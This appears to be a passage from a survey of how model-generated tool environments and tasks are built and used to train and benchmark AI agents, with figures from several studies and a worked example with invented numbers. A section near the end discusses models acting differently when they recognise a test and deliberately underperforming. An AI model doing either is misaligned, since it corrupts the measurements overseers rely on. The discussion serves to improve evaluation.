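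In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) use simulation on a much larger scale to produce training data. They found that a model asked directly for tools tends to produce trivial ones, such as a function that deletes a document. They therefore start with 100 fields and have a model divide each field into subfields, each subfield into tasks and each task into tools. In financial trading, one path leads through options strategies to an option-price calculator that takes seven inputs and can return six different error messages. The process produced 85,447 tools in 6,800 environments.

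None of these tools has code behind it. When an agent calls one, an ordinary program first checks the tool's name and the form of the inputs. A model then checks whether the inputs make sense, such as whether a start date comes before the end date. If the call is valid, the model writes a response that should agree with a written record of the environment's state. For example, a flight-booking tool should refuse a booking if the record shows no free seats. If the record contains nothing relevant to the call, the model invents plausible data.

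Castellani and colleagues sent each tool 8 to 10 test calls to find out which tools the model can simulate reliably. Some calls had missing or malformed inputs, some broke a rule specific to the tool, and some were valid. A model acting as judge read the tool's description, the call and the response, and decided whether the response was right. The researchers kept the 73,883 tools (86%) with at most one wrong response. The judge was right in 97% of the 698 cases where they knew the correct verdict.

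The simulator handled 95.9% of malformed calls correctly, but only 83.6% of rule-breaking calls and 82.5% of valid ones. It did worst on valid calls mainly because some tool descriptions didn't specify how the tool should behave. The paper gives two figures for overall accuracy: about 86% (the average of these rates) and about 94% (implied by the spread of mistakes across tools). In 58% of the mistakes, the simulator returned an error for a valid call, so an agent's correct call would sometimes fail for no apparent reason.

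In a separate check, the simulator imitated 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run as code. It matched the real output in 151 of 161 calls. Most mismatches came from performing steps in a different order, such as checking a password before or after the inputs.

To make a task, a model proposes a chain of tools and writes a small step and the correct call for each one. An agent attempts each step in the simulator, and the tool's output updates the record before the next step. A model then combines the steps into one request. The grader compares the agent's calls and the final record with the reference. Since an agent has already completed every step, a missing tool should not make the task impossible.

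A task can pass these checks and still not make sense for a shop. In one published example, a customer returns two items with defective screens, and the agent has to use eight tools to process the return. The refund of $649.48 is correct for the price and tax. But the customer asked for an exchange, and an agent that arranged one would fail. The reference solution also puts the defective items back in stock.

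### How well models keep track of state

A refund may change the order's status, the customer's balance and a payment log, and a simulator has to keep all three consistent. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how well models do this. They took 400 recorded tool calls from 167 environments that run as code, and asked seven models to predict the tool's reply and any changes to the data. Each model could see the data before the call and the code of the tool. These are the results for four of the models:

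| Model | Data right when the call changes nothing | Data right when the call changes something | Reply right when the call changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% |

Accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes rose. The seven models got the data right in 36% to 72% of calls that made one change, but in at most 4% of calls that made five.

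The replies were often right even when the data were wrong. This accounted for 50% to 64% of four models' errors on calls that made three or more changes. In the shop, the agent would read that the refund had gone through, but the order record would be unchanged. If the agent looked up the order later, it might issue a second refund. Even if the agent did everything right, a grader that checked the data would record a failure.

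Liu and colleagues scored predictions strictly, counting a whole prediction as wrong if any field was wrong. Some fields record when the code ran, which no model could have predicted. The models in the main comparison also answered without extended reasoning. A simulator for an invented tool has more freedom than these models had, because nobody has fixed the right response in advance. But its responses must still be consistent with its earlier ones, which is difficult when calls change several records.

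A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the job got the data right in 45.3% of all 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. It also scored close to zero when a call made five or more changes.

### Environments written as programs

Code that records a refund keeps the record until other code changes it, so program synthesis largely avoids this problem. The generated code can still contain bugs. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, describe a process that writes environments as programs and then tests them:

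1. A model reads tasks from two existing collections and keeps those that depend on stored data, such as a request to cancel a particular order. It infers what kind of environment each task belongs to, and the system removes near-duplicates.
2. For each environment, a model plans the kinds of data, the rules and the tools.
3. It writes the plan as a Python program in which variables hold the data and each tool is a function. The system discards programs with syntax errors.
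4. A testing model, which cannot see the code, sends a valid or deliberately invalid call, such as a request to delete a file that does not exist. The program runs the call. A checking model then reads the code, the result and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved properly.

Step 4 repeats 100 times, and the system keeps an environment only if at least 85% of the calls pass. It rejected 28.2% of the 266 environments, leaving 191. The most common faults were code that used the wrong type of data or referred to something that didn't exist, followed by inconsistent handling of state. The remaining environments have 18.6 tools on average, of which 8.1 can change data.

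An environment with broken tools could pass the 85% threshold. If the test calls are spread evenly across 18 tools, two could fail every time and the environment would still score 89%. Any task that needed either tool would be impossible to complete.

A model next fills each environment with starting data and writes tasks that suit the data. It breaks each task into a checklist and writes a short function to test each item against the final data. The agent's score is the share of these functions that pass. Because the functions test only the final data, an agent can reach the result by any route. Song and colleagues produced about 7,000 scenarios this way.

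They do not require a reference solution for each task. When they collected runs for training, they removed those in which a model judged the task impossible, so some tasks may have been impossible. They also compared several models on 50 scenarios and found that stronger models succeeded more often. This suggests that the checking functions reward skill, but stronger models could still succeed more often if a fair number of the tasks were impossible.

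*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) starts from documentation instead of existing tasks. A search agent identifies gaps in the environments built so far and finds online descriptions of software that would fill them. A coding agent designs a database and writes the tools. A test agent then checks that the tools match their descriptions, run without crashing, return the expected results and change the database correctly. If a check fails, the test agent reports the likely cause, and the coding agent repairs the code and rebuilds the environment. This continues until every check passes or the agents reach a revision limit.

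Xu and colleagues built 85 environments with 842 tools in seven domains, including commerce, travel and finance, and report a success rate of 92.9% for this process. That rate is higher than EnvScaler's, but EnvFactory repairs its failures while EnvScaler discards them, and the two systems apply different tests.

The instructions to the coding agent show how the generated programs differ from real software. Tools are not allowed to read the computer's clock or contact outside services. The current time is a stored value, so that the same calls always produce the same result. Reference data, such as a table of tax rates, should have 10 to 20 entries, far fewer than a real shop might need.

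To make sure that an agent can get the information a task requires, EnvFactory also maps which tools produce inputs for which others. A tool for booking a hotel may need an internal hotel number that no customer would know, so the system adds a tool that returns hotel numbers before it includes the booking tool in a task. A model then writes the customer's requests and makes them less explicit, for example by replacing an order number with a phrase like "my last order". Agents attempt each request several times, and the system takes the best attempt as the reference.

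### Starting from real software

In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a method for using real programs to supply some of the detail that a model would otherwise have to invent. They argue that models left to invent tools mostly produce ones that look up information. Such tools made up more than 75% of the total, and in some cases more than 90%, in two model-generated training collections and in ToolLLM's collection of online APIs. A generated shop, for example, might have many tools for finding an order but hardly any for changing one. Generated collections can nevertheless include a larger share of tools that change data, as 44% of EnvScaler's do.

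Shi and colleagues collected the source code of 1,174 MCP servers with 14,395 tools. Running so many real servers would require accounts, installation and maintenance, so they had a model rewrite each tool as a standalone Python function. The model also wrote tests for each function. It first tried to reproduce everything the original tool did. If the tests failed, it could simplify the inner workings but had to keep the same inputs and outputs. The researchers discarded tools that never passed, along with environments that had fewer than three tools or only very easy ones. This left 9,488 tools on 707 servers.

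The model had simplified 4,157 of the surviving tools, or 44%. Experts examined 100 of these and found that 94 kept their core function. This audit is better evidence than the tests, because a model that misunderstands a tool can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. However, the average difficulty of the simplified tools fell from 3.1 to 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, while that of the other tools barely changed.

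Source code is less useful when a tool only passes requests to a company's private system, as a tool for Slack or Instagram does. *MCP-Persona*, a benchmark by Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), copies such tools by recording how they respond to calls. The researchers set up test accounts for 12 personal applications, and people wrote valid calls for each tool. A model added various invalid calls to find out how the real service reports errors. The model then used the recorded responses to write a Python program that imitates the tool. People checked each of the benchmark's 173 tasks. The copies should be most accurate in situations like those recorded, because the model had to guess how the service would behave in others.

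In *C-World*, Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,571 working tools instead of generating them. The tools come from 276 servers and cover 204 applications, such as Gmail and GitHub. The team used accounts created for the purpose to check that each tool was available on its server, ran when given valid inputs, and returned a usable response. A model still writes the tasks, and a program between the agent and the tools can add failures, such as a timeout or an expired login, to test whether the agent recovers.

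Live services charge for use, limit requests and sometimes stop working, so C-World can also simulate its tools. The simulator works from each tool's definition, a log of the session, and a card that describes how tools of that kind usually respond. Xi and colleagues ran nine models on the same 50 tasks with live and simulated tools. They report a correlation of 0.883 between the two rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Their published scores give this figure if the live ranking is taken after the agent's first turn, but the correlation is 0.60 with the final live scores. GPT-5.2, for example, came third with simulated tools and seventh in the final live results.

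### Comparing the methods

These systems start from different material and apply different checks:

| System | Starting point | What passed the checks | What responds to a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthTools | 100 fields of work | 73,883 of 85,447 tools (86%) | A model |
| EnvScaler | Existing tasks | 191 of 266 environments (72%) | Generated code |
| EnvFactory | Online documentation | 92.9% of environments | Generated code |
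| Shi and colleagues | Code of real servers | 9,488 of 14,395 tools (66%) | Rewritten code |
| C-World | Real servers | 5,571 tools | Live services or a model |

The percentages don't rank the systems by quality, because a stricter test lowers the pass rate.

The generated environments are all cheap compared with hand-written ones such as API-Bank's. EnvScaler's environments cost about $1 each, three quarters of it for testing, and each scenario adds about 6 cents. SynthTools processes 977,000 tokens per environment, 97% of them to check the tools. Once built, a generated program costs almost nothing to run, whereas a simulator has to call a model every time the agent uses a tool.

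Simulation makes variety easier to achieve because a model can imitate any tool it can describe, including one that would be hard to program. SynthTools has about 20 times as many tools as EnvScaler. Many of these could be near-duplicates, so Castellani and colleagues measured how similar the tools' descriptions were and found that only 9% of the comparisons exceeded their threshold for near-duplicates. However, tools with different descriptions may still require the same skills.

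How closely an environment resembles real software is harder to measure. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their generated business rules and data may differ from those of real systems, and that their environments leave out slow connections and realistic patterns of error. Their tests check whether a tool does what the generated plan requires, but the plan may be unrealistic. Li and colleagues find that researchers across the field have established methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure its variety, complexity or resemblance to real software. Conversion and collection make this resemblance easier to check, because researchers can compare the result with an existing program.

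Success is easiest to check when the environment is a program, because a grader can read the final data directly. In a simulation, a model writes the final data, so an error in the data can make a correct run look like a failure. With live services, a grader may not be able to see all the data or reset it for the next run. C-World uses the log of tool calls to check things such as their form and order, and has three models vote on whether the agent completed the task.

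### What training results show

Since most of these environments are for training, their developers usually judge them by whether agents trained in them improve on existing benchmarks. Xu and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen3-8B before training, after training with EnvScaler and after training with EnvFactory:

| Benchmark | Before | EnvScaler | EnvFactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn tasks | 41.3% | 51.9% | 49.0% |
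| MCP-Atlas, 291 tasks | 5.2% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 32.0% | 38.0% | 44.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 43.0% | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 21.9% | 15.8% | 13.2% |

Practice with generated tools can improve an agent's use of tools that other people wrote. EnvFactory achieved its gains with 2,575 training tasks, compared with 11,572 for EnvScaler, although both training sets lowered the score on telecom tasks. Simulated tools can also help. Qwen3-4B's score on API-Bank rose from 76.1% to 81.3% after training on SynthTools.

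The gains do not seem to require environments that resemble the benchmark. Song and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the half of their environments most similar to BFCL's and another on the least similar half. The two copies did about equally well, and both beat the untrained model.

Some other gains do come from familiarity with a benchmark. Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on APIGen-MT, a collection of 5,000 conversations set in the same two environments as τ-bench. The model's τ-bench score rose from 20.2% to 33.9%, but its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 6.9% to 3.0%.

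Gains that carry over to unfamiliar tools are evidence that generated environments are useful for training, but they do not by themselves show that the environments are valid tests. A pilot can learn to land in a flight simulator with a faulty fuel gauge, but an examiner could not use that simulator to test how well she manages fuel. Castellani and colleagues themselves consider hand-built environments and real APIs the natural choice for evaluation, because a test needs repeatable results and verifiable answers.

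## What a score in a generated environment measures

Hand-crafted tools limit what a benchmark measures because designers think of only some of the tools that the work requires. Generated environments can have the same limit, even though a model can write far more tools than a team of people has time for. A model that generates a simulated shop also determines the shop's functions, and it can omit address changes just as a person can. If it then writes tasks to suit those functions, the tools will cover every task, so the tasks won't reveal the omission.

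### What generation can add

The main argument for generated tests is their low cost. Song and colleagues paid about a dollar per environment. At that price, a team could test agents in hundreds of fields, replace tasks before models memorize them, and offer several toolsets for the same task.

New tasks solve the problem Cheng and colleagues ran into, where models answered from memory after losing their tools. However, a benchmark that replaces all its tasks every month can't show whether agents have improved, because the new tasks may be easier. To measure improvement, its designers would have to keep some tasks secret and reuse them in every version.

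Varying the tools is also easier in an artificial environment. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox of questions about places and calculations, then changed its tools in controlled ways. They replaced meaningful names with labels like "Tool_2A3D", merged a chain of tools into one, and reversed the order in which two tools depend on each other. They also changed the multiplier in a calculation from 0.5 to 0.1 and updated its description to match. An agent that still multiplies by 0.5 is relying on its training instead of the description. Agents built on a small Qwen model scored near-perfectly with the original tools but did worse after such changes. A benchmark with one fixed toolset would have missed this weakness.

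### Three designs

In the simplest design, one model generates an environment and every agent works in it. As in a hand-built environment, the score then measures performance with one toolset, and the ranking may favor models that happen to suit those tools.

Researchers can instead sample many generated environments and average the scores. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's luck with any one benchmark would matter less. But environments from one generator may share its habits. With $h$ generators, $k$ environments from each and $n$ tasks per environment, their formula can be adapted to

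$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MG}^2}{h} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ME}^2}{hk} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{hkn}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MG}^2$ measures how far models' relative strengths depend on the generator, $\sigma_{ME}^2$ measures how far they depend on the particular environment, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. Suppose the first three are 1, 0.25 and 0.5, and there are enough tasks to ignore the last. One environment gives a reliability of 0.57. A hundred environments from one generator give 0.80, which is the limit for a single generator. A hundred environments from four generators give 0.94. These reliabilities describe only how well the ranking would hold up in other model-generated environments, which may differ from real shops.

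In a third design, the tested model generates its own environment. Its score depends on how well it builds tools, how well it uses them and what it chooses to build. One model might create a shop that only handles refunds and score 95%, while another creates one that also handles exchanges and warranties and scores 70%. Researchers couldn't tell from these scores which model is better. To compare the models, they would have to give both the same customer requests, order system and permissions, and have an independent grader check the database.

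Building and using would still be combined in one number. Researchers can separate them by having the models swap tools. Suppose models A and B both score 63% with their own tools, but B scores 81% with A's tools and A scores 49% with B's. A is the better builder and B the better user. If $S_{ij}$ is the score when model $j$ uses model $i$'s tools, the average advantage of using one's own tools is

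$$\frac{S_{AA} + S_{BB} - S_{AB} - S_{BA}}{2},$$

which is -2 points in this example. Neither model seems to benefit from familiarity with its own work.

Scores are also harder to compare when an environment adapts to the agent. Li and colleagues describe systems that adjust task difficulty to the agent's current ability. This is useful for training, but in a test two agents could get the same score on tasks of very different difficulty.

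### Harder tasks with the same tools

Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE, generates new tasks for an existing environment. People usually write a customer's story first and then work out which tools it requires. TASTE starts with the sequence of tools:

1. A small statistical model proposes sequences, choosing each tool on the basis of the two before it. A language model judges which sequences are plausible, and the statistical model learns from the verdicts.
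2. The system draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and picks a representative of each group.
3. A language model writes a customer request and database records for each chosen sequence.
4. Another model makes the task harder by adding misleading records or a difficult customer. In one airline task, the customer insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile and claims a higher membership level than he has.

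Keren and colleagues used TASTE to write 278 tasks for the airline, retail and telecom settings of τ²-bench, at a cost of $725. The average correct solution to an airline task grew from 2.8 tool calls to 11.4, and the number of different pairs of consecutive tools rose from 20 to 133. These are success rates for four of the agents on the original tasks (in a corrected version) and the generated ones, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer:

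| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |

Scores fell in 31 of 33 comparisons across 11 pairings of an agent with a simulated customer. Keren and colleagues suggest that high scores on the original tasks often reflect a saturated benchmark rather than robust skill.

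The drop has several possible causes, since the new tasks have longer solutions, more varied tool combinations and more difficult customers. The final hardening step seems to matter most. Keren and colleagues found that success rates were 36% to 55% lower after it than before. They also tried the method on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Four agents completed 50% to 60% of the generated tasks after hardening but 84% to 86% before it, so varied tool sequences were evidently not very difficult in themselves.

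TASTE widens the range of tasks without changing the toolset. Every task starts from existing tools, so coverage is 100% by construction. In the invented shop, TASTE could generate hundreds of requests that combine searching, reading, refunding and messaging in new ways, but it could not generate a request for a new address.

### Whether generated and hand-built tests rank models alike

*IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) makes one of the most direct comparisons between generated and hand-built tasks. Its system breaks a company's policy into rules, estimates which rules are likely to come up together, and writes conversations that test several at once. Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 conversations each for τ-bench's airline and retail settings, kept τ-bench's tools, and tested six models. The correlation between scores on the generated and hand-built tasks was 0.98 for airline and 0.92 for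 retail. No two models swapped ranks in the airline setting, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied on the generated tasks. In retail, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped.

These six models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The gaps between models matched less closely, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet leading GPT-4o by 18 points on the hand-built retail tasks and by 3 points on the generated ones. The grading also differed. τ-bench checks the final database, while a model judged whether agents in Levi and Kadar's conversations had followed the policy.

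TASTE's results agree less consistently with those from the hand-built tasks. Rank correlations calculated from Keren and colleagues' published scores range from about 0.3 to 0.97 across the three settings and two simulated customers. For the same five agents on airline tasks, the correlation is -0.1 when Gemini 3 Flash plays the customer and 0.82 when GPT-5.2 does. With so few agents and only 50 tasks, chance could explain much of this difference, but the choice of simulated customer may matter too.

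Generated tasks can also fail to distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. On 24 original AppWorld tasks, the four agents' scores ranged from 42% to 88%. On the generated tasks, the best and worst scores were only 2 points apart before hardening and 10 points apart after.

*AgentSearchBench* (2026) studies a related problem, how to search a large collection of agents for one that suits a job. It reports that generated requests ranked search methods in the same order as realistic requests did, but that realistic requests were harder. One reason is that the collection may have no suitable agent for a realistic request. Generated tool tests can have the same bias, because a task written for existing tools always has a suitable tool.

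None of these studies used generated tools. No published study seems to compare model rankings in hand-built environments with rankings in environments where a model also wrote the tools, so the agreement that Levi and Kadar found may not extend to environments with generated tools.

### What the generator leaves out

A generator with incomplete information about real companies can omit rules or tools that they have. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used Levi and Kadar's system with five models to generate airline and retail tasks. Three models, two of which had also generated some of the tasks, rated them all, and the tasks from stronger generators generally received higher ratings. In the low-rated tasks, the description of correct behavior often invented steps or left out required ones. In one, a passenger wants to cancel a flight, but the description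 has the agent modify the booking first. It also leaves out asking why he is canceling, which the policy requires, so an agent that followed the policy could lose credit.

Hand-built benchmarks have omissions too. Koren and colleagues counted a policy rule as covered if at least three tasks had a customer who tried to get around it. The 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, a corrected successor to the earlier versions, covered 31% or 46% of the rules, depending on which model judged them. The generated airline sets had more chances to reach three because they had 100 tasks each, but the hand-built tasks also had fewer violations per task (0.4 to 0.6, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 in the best generated sets). Levi and Kadar's generated tasks also exposed a weakness in obtaining customers' consent, which τ-bench doesn't grade.

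Both comparisons measure omissions against a written policy that the generator could read, so they can't reveal common requests that the policy omits. To find those, the designers would have to compare the generated tasks with the shop's real inbox.

### Losing the hardest tasks

Because some generated tasks are impossible, designers often discard those that a reference model can't solve. This also removes solvable tasks that are too hard for the reference model. Suppose a generator writes 100 solvable tasks, the reference model solves 60, and a better agent solves those 60 and 20 more. The better agent scores 80% on the full set and the reference model scores 60%, but after the filter removes the 40 tasks that the reference model failed, both score 100%.

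TASTE reduces this problem in two ways. It first runs the stored sequence of tool calls to confirm that the tools can produce the intended result, a check that doesn't depend on any model's skill. It then has Gemini 3 Flash attempt the task with hints, to check that the customer's instructions contain enough information. The hints are a shuffled list of the correct calls with some inputs hidden, and they let the model pass tasks it would fail alone. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash completed only 34% of the final airline tasks in the table above.

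The check rejects some sound tasks. Keren and colleagues tried it on hand-built tasks that other researchers had already labeled sound or faulty, and it accepted 75% of the sound airline tasks and 83% of the sound retail tasks. When a hardened task failed the check repeatedly, TASTE used an easier version instead, so it was probably most likely to drop the hardest versions.

Of the retail tasks that passed the check, 97% were sound, partly because only nine of the 86 tasks were faulty to begin with. About two of those nine must have passed. If half of a generator's new tasks were faulty and the check accepted the same proportions of sound and faulty tasks, only about 79% of the accepted tasks would be sound. However, Keren and colleagues examined the 15 generated tasks that no agent had solved and found them all sound.

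### Errors that the generator and the tested model share

A model may do better on a test it wrote because it repeats, when answering, the mistakes it made when writing the test. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when seven models generated questions in mathematics and language understanding. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

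An agent test can have a wrong expected final state, just as an exam can have a wrong answer key. For example, a generator might produce a refund function and a grader that both treat delivery charges as refundable on late returns, when under the shop's real rule they aren't. A closely related model may make the same mistake and pass, while an agent that follows the real rule fails. Running the reference solution wouldn't expose the error, because the solution contains the same error.

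*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an independent grader reduces models' bias toward themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for a translation test and graded all three models' translations. On average, each ranked itself first. Replacing the model's own grading with an independent metric reduced this bias by 83% for Claude, 52% for Gemini and 19% for GPT-4.1. The rest came from the texts, which suited the model that had written them. The test used languages such as Bemba and Luo, in which models tend to write repetitive text, so the effect may be smaller in other settings.

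When a model generates its own test, an independent grader is necessary but not sufficient. Using several generators also helps. Yuan and colleagues had models contribute topics, rephrase one another's questions and compare answers. They then gave less weight to tests whose results differed from the combined result. The correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

In the agent studies, models show no obvious advantage on tasks that they or related models generated. GPT-4o generated Levi and Kadar's conversations and scored 17 points higher on the retail ones than on τ-bench retail, but four of the other five models also gained 12 to 17 points. Gemini models wrote TASTE's tasks, yet in every setting in the table, Gemini 3 Flash lost more points on them than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

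Shared preferences are also a problem when models judge benchmark quality. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated generated science benchmarks above human-made ones. Each judge had generated some of the benchmarks. Claude gave GPT's benchmarks the highest average, so neither judge simply preferred its own work. But both may prefer the way models write tasks, and their agreement doesn't rule that out.

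### Recognizing an artificial environment

A model may behave differently in what looks like a test than in real use. This matters most when researchers want to measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic released two open-source tools for measuring such tendencies in 2025. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation, and an auditing model plays the user, makes up tools and their responses, and tries to draw out worrying behavior. Another model then scores the transcript. With Bloom, the researcher names one behavior, such as flattery, and models generate many scenarios to measure how often it appears.

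Suppose a model would misuse a customer's data in 10% of cases if it believed the shop was real, but never if it recognized a test. If it recognizes half the scenarios as tests, the measured rate will be 5%. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

Generated data often contains clues that it is artificial. Levi and Kadar published an example in which a green yoga mat and a blue one share the item number 9876543210, and the product number is 1234567890. TASTE's customers have reservations numbered ABC123 and XYZ789. Simulated tools can also return contradictory results.

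Hand-built environments are artificial too, and designers can make either kind more realistic by copying the format of real records. They can also mix generated transcripts with real ones and ask people or another model to tell them apart. If the judges do no better than chance, the generated transcripts probably contain no obvious clues to their origin, though the tested model might notice one the judges missed. In a test of skill, it matters less whether the model recognizes that the environment is artificial, unless it deliberately underperforms.

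### A crossed design for the shop

The shop's designers could apply these remedies in a test that pairs every model with every toolset. They would take 100 requests from the inbox and, before anyone writes a tool, record how the order database should look after each one. They would then prepare four toolsets: the original four functions, a shell, and two sets that models from different companies generate from the order system's documentation. All four would act on copies of the same system with the same permissions, including permission to change addresses.

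Three models from other companies attempt every request three times with every toolset, which makes 3,600 runs. Keren and colleagues paid between 2 and 49 cents per run, depending on the model, so the runs would cost between $72 and $1,764 at those prices.

All the toolsets share one grader. It checks the parts of the database that the request concerns and rejects unwanted changes elsewhere, so an agent can complete the request through any sequence of steps. If a request only needs an answer, the grader checks the agent's message for the required facts.

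The designers also record whether they know a working route for each request with each toolset, and correct the record if an agent finds one. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Toolset | Requests with a known route | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four original functions | 60 | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Generated toolset P | 85 | 72% | 70% | 58% |
| Generated toolset Q | 80 | 70% | 66% | 56% |
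| Shell | 95 | 80% | 84% | 64% |

Replacing the original functions with a shell raises scores by 28 points on average, twice the average gap of 14 points between Model A and Model C. There is no known way to complete 40 of the requests with the original functions, so missing tools probably account for most of Model A's failures with that toolset. Model C scores lowest with every toolset, which is good evidence that it is less skilled than the other models across this range of tools.

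The order of A and B is less certain. B leads by 4 points with the shell and trails with every other toolset. If the two models get different results on a fifth of the requests, the standard error of the gap with one toolset is about $\sqrt{0.2/100}$, or 4.5 points, so the reversal could be chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 500 requests.

A shop owner who has already chosen a toolset needs only one row of the table. Her question is also easier to answer. On the leaderboards Hardy and colleagues studied, rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness had a reliability of at least 0.94, but the reliability of rankings of the models themselves was between 0.15 and 0.84.

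One generated toolset has no known way to fulfill 15 of the requests, and the other has none for 20. The designers can see these gaps only because the requests came from customers. If the generators had also written the requests, both toolsets would probably have appeared complete.
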